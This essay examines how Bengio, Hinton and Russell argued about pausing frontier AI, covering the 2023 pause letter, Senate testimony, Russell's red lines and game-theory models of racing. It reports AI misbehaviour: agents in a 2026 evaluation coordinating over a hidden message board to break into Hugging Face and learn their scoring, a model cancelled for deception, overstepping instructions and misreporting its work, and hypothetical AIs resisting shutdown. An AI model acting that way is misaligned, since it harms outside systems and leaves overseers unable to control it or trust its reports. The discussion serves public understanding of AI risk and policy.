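# Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell on halting frontier AI development

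## The 2023 pause letter and how the three responded

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell are computer scientists who helped build modern artificial intelligence and now warn about where it is heading. Since 2023 they have been prominent in a dispute over frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the systems developers are training to surpass them. People in that dispute often conflate whether stopping the work would be desirable with whether it would be possible.

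Bengio is a professor at the University of Montreal and the founder of Mila, the Quebec AI institute. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, among the highest honours in computer science, with Hinton and Yann LeCun. Journalists, including at Fortune (2023), often call the three laureates the "godfathers of AI". Hinton co-wrote a 1986 paper on back-propagation, the procedure a neural network uses to reduce its errors. Carrier Management (2023) called the paper a milestone for the networks behind today's AI. He left Google in the spring of 2023 after a decade there, and he shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. Russell is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, where he co-founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI. He wrote the field's standard textbook with Peter Norvig, and his 2019 book *Human Compatible* is about the problem of controlling AI.

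The argument about a halt reached the general public through *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), a short open letter from the Future of Life Institute. The institute, a non-profit founded in 2014, works on extreme risks from technology. It dates the letter 22 March, but most of the press covered it a week later.

### What the signatories asked for

The letter's central request was for all AI laboratories to immediately stop training "AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest language model, released that same month. The request applied only to training. The Future of Life Institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published on 31 March, that companies could keep selling and using systems already on the market, that other AI research could continue, and that only a very small number of developers were able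 to train models more powerful than GPT-4.

The pause had to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors". A laboratory that stopped in secret would give its rivals no reason to stop, and an announcement that nobody could check would give them little more. For this reason, verification, the means by which parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it, comes up in every later proposal. If one leading developer stayed out, the pause would give it the lead. The drafters did not explain how outsiders would check that laboratories had stopped.

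The letter called on governments to "step in and institute a moratorium" if the laboratories could not arrange a pause quickly. It set no deadline for the laboratories and named no governments.

The letter asked laboratories and independent experts to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Any system that followed the protocols would have to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", which is close to the standard of proof in a criminal trial. However, the note attached to the phrase cites as precedent the OECD's AI principles, under which systems should not pose an "unreasonable safety risk". That is a much weaker standard, which an ordinary car meets even though it might well not be safe beyond a reasonable doubt.

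Developers were also to help policymakers build up the governance of AI. The list has seven entries:

- regulators dedicated to AI
- tracking of the most capable systems and of large stocks of computing power
- watermarks and similar tools for telling synthetic material from real
- auditing and certification
- legal liability for harm
- public money for safety research
- institutions able to cope with economic and political disruption

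Earlier in its text, the letter says developers should build powerful AI systems only once "we are confident that their effects will be positive" and their risks manageable. Unlike the six-month pause, this rule has no set end date, because it depends on a finding that might come in four months or never. The letter connects the two only by calling for a pause of "at least" six months. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* quotes Bengio telling reporters at the launch that society would need more than half a year to work out its answers, "but we have to start somewhere". The institute conceded in its FAQ that the governance work would also take longer than six months.

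Bengio and Russell both signed the letter because they thought developers should show that their systems are safe before going further. The Future of Life Institute names both as experts its staff consulted while writing it. The other signatories first saw the text when the institute asked them to sign. Computing's *1000 researchers, CEOs* listed Russell on launch day beside Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak among some 1,100 names. A few of those early names were false because the letter leaked before its embargo ended and pranksters added people to it. The institute tightened its checks, and the letter's page now shows 31,810 signatures.

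Hinton did not sign the letter, Fortune (2023) reported when he left Google. It also quoted him opposing companies scaling AI up further "until they have understood whether they can control it". Within days he was calling a pause "utterly unrealistic" (Fortune, 2023). So he accepted something close to the letter's rule about confidence but dismissed its six-month pause as impractical.

### Pause, moratorium, halt, slowdown

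Almost everyone involved used several words for the same request. In its announcement, Mila described it as a call for laboratories to "immediately halt" training. Fortune (2023) called it a "six-month moratorium" in its launch report and a "ban" a month later. Bengio moved from "Let's slow down" to "we need to pause" in a single press conference. These words mean different things, and distinguishing between them resolves many apparent contradictions between the three scientists.

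A pause is a temporary stop to training systems above a stated level of capability. A moratorium is a pause that governments impose. "Halt" is the broadest term, covering any stop to frontier development, whether temporary or indefinite, voluntary or imposed. In a slowdown, developers continue at a deliberately reduced rate, which participants in the 2026 debate call "pacing".

In these terms, the signatories asked for a pause, with a moratorium as a fallback. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone, wanted an indefinite halt. He wrote in TIME that six months would be better than nothing, but he had not signed because the letter was "asking for too little to solve it". People could therefore decline to sign for opposite reasons. Someone could also doubt that a pause can happen without opposing a slowdown.

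### Objections and the organisers' replies

The most prominent complaint about the letter's lack of detail came from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said at MIT on 13 April that it was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). Business Insider reported that he agreed with parts of the letter and pointed out that OpenAI had spent more than six months on GPT-4 between training and release.

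Altman had a point, because no one can directly measure whether a system is "more powerful than GPT-4", and a developer cannot be sure how capable a system will be until it has trained it. Two weeks before he spoke, the institute had addressed this problem in its FAQ. It said that most researchers accept the total computation used in a training run as a good proxy for the power of the resulting system, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. Outsiders could check computation more easily than capability, but the FAQ did not include a figure for the threshold, and without one a laboratory could not have known whether its next run was allowed.

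Altman also disclosed at MIT that OpenAI was not then training a successor to GPT-4. In May he told a Senate hearing that the company had no plans to start on GPT-5 within six months. The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023) reported this remark alongside Google's work on its own next model, Gemini. OpenAI's schedule implied a gap about as long as the pause the signatories wanted, but the letter required a pause to be public, verifiable and shared by all the key actors. Altman had made the gap public, but OpenAI could change its schedule at any time, no outsider was checking it, and its main rival was still developing a new model.

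In *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was spending the year at OpenAI but wrote in a personal capacity, questioned the length of the pause. He did not think extreme caution absurd, but he asked, "Why six months? Why not six weeks or six years?" He also asked the harder question of how anyone would ever know that it was safe to resume. If ignorance of the consequences justifies stopping now, it may justify stopping permanently. He thought Yudkowsky at least had a consistent reply, that scaling should wait until researchers understand their systems well enough to explain mathematically why they will do no harm. The letter's signatories had no agreed reply. A friend of Aaronson's who had signed gave him the humbler reason that academics needed time to finish studying one model before the next made their papers obsolete.

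Another worry was that other countries, usually China, would catch up. The Future of Life Institute argued that nobody "wins" by developing a system that may be uncontrollable, and that six months is too short for others to close the gap.

The second part holds if the pause actually lasts six months. Henry Kautz, an AI researcher who commented under Aaronson's essay, doubted a pause would end on time. He thought a government moratorium would outgrow its limits, and that the United States and Europe would lose years of research funding "while China kept charging ahead". The organisers were badly placed to rebut him, because they had already granted that the work they wanted done would take longer than six months. Extending the pause to fit that work would have needed a different defence, since a pause that long would have harmed the leaders' position.

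In the discussion below Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*, the philosopher Andrew Sepielli raised a version of the worry that does not depend on China. He worried that conscientious developers would slow down while others ignored the letter, leaving the technology to those least inclined to be careful. The condition that the pause include "all key actors" is meant to prevent this, but the letter cannot enforce it.

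Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist and president of the institute, gave a fuller answer on China that September to Semafor's Reed Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*. He called the problem "overhyped" and a favourite of lobbyists. He argued that the Chinese Communist Party had been stricter with its technology companies than Washington had been with American ones, because it feared that one of them might build something able to overthrow it. Each government could therefore start by restraining its own companies out of self-interest, and negotiate with other governments afterwards. This argument is more persuasive for a system that everyone expects to escape control than for one expected to provide only an economic or military edge, and governments may not be able to tell in advance which kind they are dealing with.

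### Signing without expecting a pause

The letter drew 30,000 signatures, but Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, found that almost none of the signatories they heard from had signed with much hope of a six-month pause. More than a few thought it unrealistic or even the wrong step. The two MIT students sent 143 emails, to the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public and to nearly all the early signatories with MIT ties. They received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people.

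Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, did not believe that "anybody that signed that letter would actually expect a six-month pause". Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" but signed anyway. They wanted attention. Some hoped to give cautious companies an excuse to slow down, and others hoped to alert regulators or the public. Every contributor thought AI development was moving too fast, though most worried more about misinformation, lost jobs and concentrated power than about extinction.

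This was a course paper, and its writers acknowledge that their sample was small and drawn in a biased way. About a quarter of the people they approached responded, and there is no way to tell whether strong supporters of the pause were more likely to reply than doubters. They also give a total of over 50,000 signatures, which does not match the institute's count. Neither Bengio nor Russell is among the contributors they name, so the paper does not show what those two expected. It does make Hinton's absence from the list of signatories look less like a rift, because many who signed shared his forecast that the request would probably fail and differed from him only on whether it was still worth making.

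### The outcome

The forecast was right. Six months later, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) found the work "still charging ahead", and Gizmodo (2023) compared the supposed pause to a starting gun. At the first anniversary Anthony Aguirre (2024), the institute's executive director, wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the companies "have not paused" and had if anything sped up. He had already changed his wording by September 2023, when he told Axios that a coming British summit was the best hope for "slowing down" AI development.

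The organisers could point to political effects. The same anniversary essay lists an American executive order on safety testing, a declaration by 28 countries at that British summit, and the European Parliament's vote for the AI Act. It is hard to say how much of this the letter caused, since ChatGPT had given governments other reasons to act. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, thought the letter had done harm, and complained to Axios that its "virtue signaling" had made its authors lose credibility with the developers they needed to persuade.

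Judging by their statements in the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), Bengio and Russell were more encouraged than Hoffman. Bengio welcomed the "groundswell of alarm" and the openness of lawmakers, and urged them to keep moving. Russell returned to his joke in which aliens email humanity to announce their arrival and get an out-of-office reply. He wrote that after the letter, humanity had come back to the office and read the email. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had also signed the letter, was less positive. He said there had been plenty of talk but "not enough action" and no new laws.

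Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that he had never expected the companies to stop. He said many of their leaders had privately wanted a pause, but competition had caught them in a "race to the bottom", and "no company can pause alone". On this account, a company that stops by itself falls behind without making anyone safer, because its rivals build the dangerous system anyway, so all of them continue even if each would prefer that all of them stopped. Tegmark named none of the leaders, and executives have an obvious motive for telling a campaigner that competition leaves them no choice. He now wanted governments to agree safety standards and forbid anything more powerful until it met them. The pause would last as long as companies needed to comply, instead of a fixed six months, and would no longer depend on their goodwill.

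## Why Bengio and Russell want safety shown first

Bengio and Russell had already told the US Senate in July 2023 that safety standards should come before more powerful systems, an idea much like Tegmark's. Russell had worked for a decade on how people could keep control of machines, and he borrowed the rule from aviation and medicine. Bengio adopted it later, after changing his mind about how fast AI was advancing.

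### Bengio's case for a slowdown

In a blog post that spring, *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, Bengio explained why he had signed the pause letter. (The Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, checks whether a person chatting by text can tell a machine from a human.) His first reason was an "unexpected acceleration" in AI, as machines could now pass for people in conversation. He admitted that he probably would not have signed such a letter a year earlier.

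Bengio's admission that he had misjudged the pace of progress makes him more credible, since he had no old position to defend. It also shows how little basis he had for predicting what would come next. His mistake taught him to distrust his forecasts, but not what the next year would bring, and he treated that uncertainty as a reason for caution.

Bengio's second reason was commercial. He wrote that since ChatGPT's release, less careful companies had been able to get ahead by cutting back on prudence and ethical oversight. He suspected that many people inside the companies were hoping for regulation that would bind everyone equally. But legislatures take time to pass laws and regulators take more time to apply them, so the law falls further behind if only the technology speeds up. Bengio wanted to close that gap by speeding up governance and slowing development.

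He wanted to slow only systems more powerful than GPT-4, as the letter proposed. He also wanted more public money for AI in health research and climate work, where he thought harmful misuse was much less likely.

Bengio called the hope of persuading the technology giants "slim". He compared the effort to climate policy, where every step in the right direction reduces future damage even if the total falls short. The comparison is weaker than it looks because a country that cuts its emissions does some good whatever its neighbours do, while a laboratory that pauses alone, on Tegmark's account, makes nobody safer. His better argument was that the letter would start a public discussion, which could happen even if no company stopped.

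### From misuse to loss of control

In the spring post, Bengio worried mostly about what people with bad intentions, or with no idea of the consequences, could do with these tools. He wrote that this was both likely and "very dangerous." He also mentioned autonomous systems that might act against human goals, but as a longer-term risk that was harder to predict. He distanced himself from longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions.

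By June he was giving much more room to loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct or shut down an AI system that acts against their interests. Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, wrote that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had cut his estimate for superhuman AI from between 20 and 100 years to between 5 and 20. He invited experts to put their own probabilities on four statements:

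- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford.
- B: given A, someone will deliberately set it a catastrophic goal.
- C: given A, someone will instruct it in a way that leaves it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for instance with a strong drive to preserve itself.
- D: even then, existing defences will protect us.

The risk of catastrophe is then roughly P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)). The middle term is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, assuming they are independent. If every probability were 50%, to take an illustrative figure, the risk would be about 19%. Without C, leaving only deliberate misuse, it would be 12.5%. So a reader who had accepted everything Bengio wrote in the spring would still have to raise their estimate of the risk to account for machines that nobody meant to be harmful.

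Bengio added that cutting the number of people with access by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the overall probability of catastrophe by almost as much. This holds only if dangerous users are rare. If a million people have access and each has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe, cutting the number to a thousand reduces the risk about a thousandfold. But if each has a one-in-a-thousand chance, the same cut only lowers the risk from near certainty to about 63%.

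In the same document, Bengio answered the objection that nobody can write safety rules for a machine that does not exist, just as nobody could have written them for airliners before the Wright brothers. He replied that he used to think so too, but that with over 100 million people using ChatGPT, AI was well past the Wright brothers' stage. He added that licensing, audits and capability tests do not require knowing a technology's exact form. He wanted to restrict access only when a superhuman system is "not demonstrably safe". That October he explained his concern to readers outside computing in "AI and Catastrophic Risk", an essay for the Journal of Democracy.

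A law that requires developers to demonstrate safety is of limited use unless someone can build a system that passes. Bengio is trying to build one through LawZero, a non-profit he launched in 2025 to develop AI that is safe by design. Its main project, which he calls Scientist AI, is a system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. In *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks*, written after a policy summit in Ottawa, Scott (2026) links this work to the case for slowing down, on the grounds that a slower roll-out would allow more time for both safe-by-design AI and regulation.

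### Russell before the Senate

On 25 July 2023, Bengio and Russell testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. The third witness was Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Russell would argue with Amodei three years later.

Russell's *Written Testimony* starts from what he calls the problem of control, which is how people can keep power forever over entities that will eventually be more powerful than they are. The usual way to build AI is to give a machine an objective and let it work out how to achieve it. If the objective is badly specified, a capable machine may do what its makers said and ruin what they wanted, just as King Midas's wish for everything he touched to turn to gold also turned his food to gold. Resisting interference, acquiring resources and deceiving people would help the machine achieve its objective.

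Russell argued that language models are worse in one respect, because nobody knows what their objectives are. Developers train them to imitate human writing, and humans write in order to persuade, sell and seduce, so a model may pick up such goals too. His example was "Sydney", a version of GPT-4 inside Microsoft's Bing search engine, which wrote pages telling the journalist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. This example proves little. Russell conceded that the evidence about ChatGPT in general is anecdotal, because nobody understands how the system works inside.

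Russell then explained why he did not expect developers to stop voluntarily. He said that AI able to do everything people can do could give everyone on Earth a respectable standard of living. He equated that to a roughly tenfold rise in world output, with a net present value of about 14 quadrillion dollars. He did not give the discount rate, so the figure is best read as an order of magnitude. He called the investments of 2023 "a rounding error" by comparison. He likened the potential gains to a magnet that pulls developers harder as they get closer, which implies that restraint will keep getting harder to impose.

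Russell's argument did not depend on the machines being close. He doubted that more data and computing power would be enough on their own, and thought that several conceptual breakthroughs were missing. But he recalled that in September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of power from atoms as "moonshine", and that Leo Szilard read this in the newspaper the next morning, went for a walk and invented the nuclear chain reaction.

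His central recommendation was that AI developers should have to show that their systems meet specified safety criteria before selling them. He wrote that providers already have to do this for nuclear power, aviation, medicines and even sandwiches. Food safety experts had assured him that there are far more rules about sandwiches than about AI. The requirement would reverse the usual practice in software, where a company releases a product and the public finds out what is wrong with it.

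### The red lines and their penalties

Russell admitted that nobody knew how to write a criterion that would exclude only the systems that threaten humanity. He therefore proposed a set of minimum requirements, each ruling out a behaviour that almost anyone would recognise as unacceptable. In *Written Statement*, a shorter document submitted to a Senate forum on AI risk in December, Russell (2023) called these prohibitions "red lines", meaning things an AI system must not do in any circumstances.

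| Behaviour | July 2023 testimony | December 2023 statement |
|---|---|---|
| Copying itself | Immediate withdrawal from the market, possible fines, and a duty on the provider to shut down every copy | Immediate termination and removal from the market, possible fines |
| Breaking into other computers | Immediate withdrawal, possible fines | Immediate termination and removal, possible fines |
| Defaming real people | Immediate withdrawal, possible fines | Immediate termination and removal, possible fines |
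| Revealing secrets | A possible further rule, for proprietary or secret material in the training data | Immediate termination and removal, possible fines, for classified information relevant to national security |
| Advising on biological or chemical weapons | No place on the market | Not among his examples |

The shutdown duty in the first row would also require providers to demonstrate beforehand that their shutdown mechanism works. Russell wanted every copy of an open-source model, which anyone can download and run, to register itself and contain code that a regulator could use to terminate it.

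Including defamation had the most immediate consequences, though it looks out of place beside self-replication. Russell noted that ChatGPT had already invented a sexual harassment charge against an American law professor and a bribery conviction for an Australian mayor. Under his rule such a system could not stay on the market. The pause letter he had signed left existing products alone, so his rule went further in this respect.

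Russell said that meeting all the requirements would not make a system safe, but he expected a side benefit. A company that has to guarantee its system will never slander anybody must learn to predict and control it, and that knowledge would also help with the larger dangers.

### Bengio at the same hearing

In *Written Testimony*, Bengio (2023) told the senators that no advanced AI system at the time was demonstrably safe against loss of control. He listed loss of control as the last of three main scenarios, after deliberate misuse and accidental harm, and thought it could arise within a few years. In this scenario, an AI that has been given a goal works out that it cannot achieve the goal if it is switched off, so it comes into conflict with anyone who tries to switch it off. He proposed banning powerful systems that are "not convincingly safe", which is close to Russell's rule.

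The two differed on when the rule should apply. Russell mostly wanted the test applied before release. Bengio wanted developers to document their safety analysis before training, before deployment, and continuously after that. He also wanted independent audits, licences for people with access to highly capable systems, registration of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and criminal law to restrict or prohibit the development of dangerous models.

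The broadest measure Bengio suggested was to impose strict requirements or outright bans on developing highly advanced AI by methods known to give it goals of its own, until there was clear evidence of safety. He named reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards. Russell testified the same day that OpenAI used a form of reinforcement learning in the last phase of training ChatGPT. Depending on how a regulator defined "highly advanced", such a ban could have stopped the main line of frontier AI development.

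Bengio thought a treaty and a United Nations agency were necessary, but in case they failed, he also asked for a network of secure laboratories in several countries, under multilateral oversight, to develop defences against rogue AI. Russell had a different answer for people who ignore the rules. He wrote that policing the spread of software is practically impossible, but only a handful of factories make the most advanced chips. Manufacturers might therefore build machines that run only programs carrying a proof of their own safety, which the hardware could check.

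### If nobody can meet the standard

Russell accepted the objection that no developer can provide such a proof for existing systems. He described language models as black boxes whose workings are "largely impossible to understand", and said that if the safety techniques then in use were nuclear power stations, they would leak constantly and explode frequently. But he did not accept that this was the regulator's problem, and wrote of the duty to show safety, "If that's not possible, so be it."

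If regulators forbid release without a demonstration of safety, and no developer can give one, no new system reaches the market. Without sales, companies have trouble paying for the next training run, so development slows or stops too. The rule can therefore lead to a halt without anyone agreeing on six months or any other period. Scott Aaronson asked the signatories of the pause letter how anyone would know when to resume. Under this rule, work resumes for whichever developer first shows that its system is safe.

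The argument is weak where it assumes that blocking sales would end training. A rule about release stops products directly, but it can stop research only by limiting the money available for it. A company could keep building models for its own use, and investors might fund it for years in the hope of a share of 14 quadrillion dollars.

The comparison to aircraft is also imperfect, because aviation regulators know what to test for and Russell conceded that AI regulators did not. "So be it" is a fair reply to a manufacturer who fails a known test. It is less satisfying when nobody has written the test, since even a careful developer would not know what to work towards. Russell did not repeat the phrase in the December statement, where he granted that "safe" was "too general and ill-defined" a requirement and asked for proofs about the red lines as a minimum. That target is definite but extremely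 hard to meet, because developers would have to prove that a system will never do something, and training had only made bad behaviour rarer.

InternetUA's *Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Russell's September 2026 arguments in The Guardian, reports that he wants no more than about a one in 100 million chance a year of losing control of superintelligent systems, those that outperform people at essentially all cognitive tasks. By contrast, he said some AI executives estimate the risk at one in ten or one in five.

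Testing alone could never establish a figure that low. By a standard statistical rule, 95% confidence that a yearly risk is below one in 100 million requires about 300 million system-years of operation without a failure. The assurance would have to come from the design, through mathematical proof or something close to it. This is why Russell asked in 2023 for research on systems that are safe by construction, and why his standard would probably keep today's kind of AI off the market for a long time. He wrote in 2026 that certifying a new aircraft takes as long as it takes, even if that is more than a year, and he thinks humanity is entitled to stop a technology that becomes unacceptably dangerous.

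### The Hugging Face breach

Russell's 2023 list included "cyberinfiltration of other computer systems". During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate the attack over several days. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation would score them. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that the agents worked together on goals that none could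 have achieved alone. METR's investigation was small, with two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spending six days at OpenAI.

Russell had picked the right behaviour three years ahead, when many people thought it sounded like science fiction. His penalty, withdrawal from the market, fits the case less well because it applies to systems on sale, and these agents were in a test. A rule that applies only at release would not have prevented the breach, which happened at the stage when a developer is supposed to find out whether a system is fit to release. The shutdown duty is more relevant, since the attack would probably not have run for days if a working mechanism had shut the system down as soon as it crossed a line.

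Bengio would require a safety analysis earlier, before training, and Russell had moved in that direction too. In a Guardian column a month before the breach, Russell called for licences and minimum safety standards before companies build frontier systems as well as before they release them, according to AI Brief's *Stuart Russell warns AI regulation may wait for disaster* (2026).

### A model that failed its tests

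In late September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done badly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reported that it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, wrote that the model was not always honest about what it had done and that it continued without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Pearl saw nothing like a machine going rogue in this behavior.

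OpenAI had withheld a product because it could not vouch for the product's behaviour. "I think it's about time," Russell told The Information for its article *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. In 2023 he had wanted the law to require developers to hold back products in such cases. But OpenAI had made this decision voluntarily, based on its own tests, and could decide differently next time. Jackson objected on similar grounds that a private company should not be making the decision at all.

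In the same interview, reported in InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), Russell called for compulsory state certification of AI before release, as for passenger aircraft, and criticised the slowdown that Anthropic's leadership was proposing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) had argued for improving AI more slowly so that work on its risks could keep up. Russell objected that this gets the order wrong, because safety requirements should not depend on how much time a slowdown provides.

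Russell also said that a machine perfectly aligned with human wishes is unattainable, and that he regrets introducing the term "value alignment" in 2014. If so, a certificate could not attest to perfect alignment, but it could cover specific behaviours, as his red lines do, or a different kind of design. Russell's candidate is the "assistance game", in which the machine does not treat its objective as fixed and keeps learning what people want. In his 2023 testimony, he conceded that the technology was far too immature for regulators to require it.

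## Why Hinton doubted that a halt was possible

Bengio and Russell worked out what the law should require of AI developers. Hinton was no less worried about where AI development might lead, but he expected competition to keep developers going whatever anyone demanded.

### Leaving Google

Hinton joined Google in 2013, when it paid $44 million for a company he had started with two of his students. He explained why he left in an interview that The New York Times published on 1 May 2023. Prakash (2023) reported in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google* that Hinton wanted to speak freely about "the dangers of A.I." and had no complaint about Google, which he called a "proper steward" of the technology.

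His age, 75, was part of the reason too, according to Brown in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. But he had also changed his mind about machines. He had long assumed that computer models were less powerful than brains. He now thought that a model with far fewer connections than a brain could hold a thousand times as much knowledge as a person, and that whatever one copy learned would be available to all the others.

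Hinton's absence from the pause letter had little to do with how dangerous he thought AI was. On 30 May 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Bengio and Russell also signed it, as did Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. It was easy for them to sign because it did not ask anyone to stop anything. Hinton has since put the chance that AI causes human extinction within 30 years at 10% to 20%, a figure that Fortune (2026) repeated in June.

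### The argument from competition

Two days after the Times interview appeared, Hinton told an MIT Technology Review conference that it might be rational to stop developing AI, but that expecting this was naive. "You can't stop Google [from] competing with Microsoft" under capitalism, he said, and the United States and China would compete in the same way. He told CNN that if America stopped, "China wouldn't". He added that AI's benefits in fields like medicine made it hard to stop.

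These obstacles need different remedies. A national law can restrain both Google and Microsoft, which is why Bengio hoped regulation would hold companies to the same rules. It cannot restrain a Chinese laboratory, so competition between countries would require an agreement between governments. Even without any competition, patients and doctors would still want the medical benefits. When Hinton told Reuters that a pause was "utterly unrealistic", he was predicting that nobody would overcome all these obstacles in time.

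Hinton was less clear about whether a halt would be good. Four days after the Times printed his remark that companies should not scale AI up until they understand whether they can control it, he tweeted that "we should continue to develop it" while putting comparable resources into safety (Daniel, 2023, *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat*). A company that took the Times remark literally would stop training larger models, but the tweet would allow it to continue. The tweet therefore conflicts with a description of Hinton as someone who wanted a halt but thought it impossible.

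He gave a fuller explanation in early 2024, at an event in Toronto held by the Vector Institute, an AI research organisation he advises. IT World Canada's *The world according to Hinton* quotes him agreeing that AI was moving too fast but adding, "I don't think we're going to solve it by slowing down", which was his main reason for not signing the letter. He said slowing down was "not feasible" because "there's too much economic gain from going fast", and that it was "not the main point".

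Hinton cited what happened at OpenAI as evidence. In November 2023 its board, whose duty was to its non-profit mission rather than to investors, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were gone. Hinton thought people had tried to slow things down in a situation "slanted entirely in favor of safety, and profits still won".

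The case is less clear than Hinton suggested. The directors said publicly that Altman had not been consistently candid with them, and they did not announce a slower development schedule. The episode does show that a board with the formal power to stop a company may be unable to use it when employees and investors stand to lose a great deal of money. But it is better evidence against relying on companies to restrain themselves than against a moratorium, because a regulator would not depend on the goodwill of OpenAI's staff.

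### Two laboratories deciding whether to pause

A small example, not Hinton's own, illustrates the competition argument. Two laboratories each choose whether to pause or race. Each cell lists laboratory A's payoff first.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If laboratory B pauses, laboratory A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. A does better by racing in either case, and so does B, so both race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had paused. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises do not help, because each laboratory would gain by breaking its promise even if it were certain the other would keep its own.

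Suppose that racing alone could also bring disaster on the laboratory that does it, which lowers the 4 to 2. If B pauses, A now does better by pausing too. Mutual pausing is then stable, because neither side gains by leaving it. Mutual racing is also stable, because pausing while the other races is still worth 0. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and the outcome depends on trust. If A thinks B will pause with probability *p*, pausing is worth 3*p* to A and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so pausing is better only when *p* is above one half.

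The same danger would presumably threaten two laboratories that are both racing. If it cuts their payoff from 1 to 0.5, A needs to be only a little more than one-third sure that B will halt for halting to be the better choice. The more the people building the technology fear it, the less they need to trust each other in order to halt.

Hinton's remarks about Google and Microsoft fit the prisoner's dilemma, but other remarks in the same talk are much closer to the stag hunt. He said that a takeover by AI would be bad for everyone, that "we're all in the same boat", and that people should therefore be able to cooperate on preventing it.

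Which of the two situations the laboratories are in depends partly on what their leaders believe. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, has dismissed Hinton's 10% to 20% figure as "not grounded on science", according to Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*. Anyone who agrees with Huang will see a 4 where Hinton sees a 2. A company that does not look far ahead will also see a 4. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*, reported that Hinton thinks technology companies are focused on short-term profits.

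### A model of racing to ruin

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. The economists Fudenberg and Koh open *Racing to Ruin* (2026) with this exchange and ask what makes coordination hard.

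In their model, two firms advance their technology at the same steady speed until they choose to stop, and a firm that stops cannot start again. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. As the leading firm advances, the danger of a disaster that ends both firms' profits forever rises or stays the same. Once both firms have stopped, the danger ends and they keep earning from what they have built.

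Fudenberg and Koh work out how far the firms will go by imagining a firm that assumes its rival is about to stop. The firm compares the percentage gain in profit from another year of development with the risk of disaster. It would continue if the gain were 10% and the risk 4%, but stop once the gain had shrunk to 5% and the risk had grown to 6%. When each firm can see immediately whether the other has stopped, and each knows the other is rational, neither goes beyond this point. A firm is willing to stop there because its rival will see it and stop too.

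This is more hopeful than Hinton's forecast, but it depends on the firms being able to see when another stops. If that news travels slowly enough, racing forever can become self-enforcing, and disaster is then certain. If it travels faster, the firms always stop eventually, though each would prefer to wait for confirmation that another has stopped first.

Trust matters as much, because the rival in Fudenberg and Koh's model may be a "crazy type" that will never stop. If a firm thinks this is likely enough, every equilibrium (a set of choices that neither firm would change alone) ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms may either stop at once or race until disaster. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. A little more transparency can do harm when trust is moderate, because it makes waiting for proof more attractive than stopping first.

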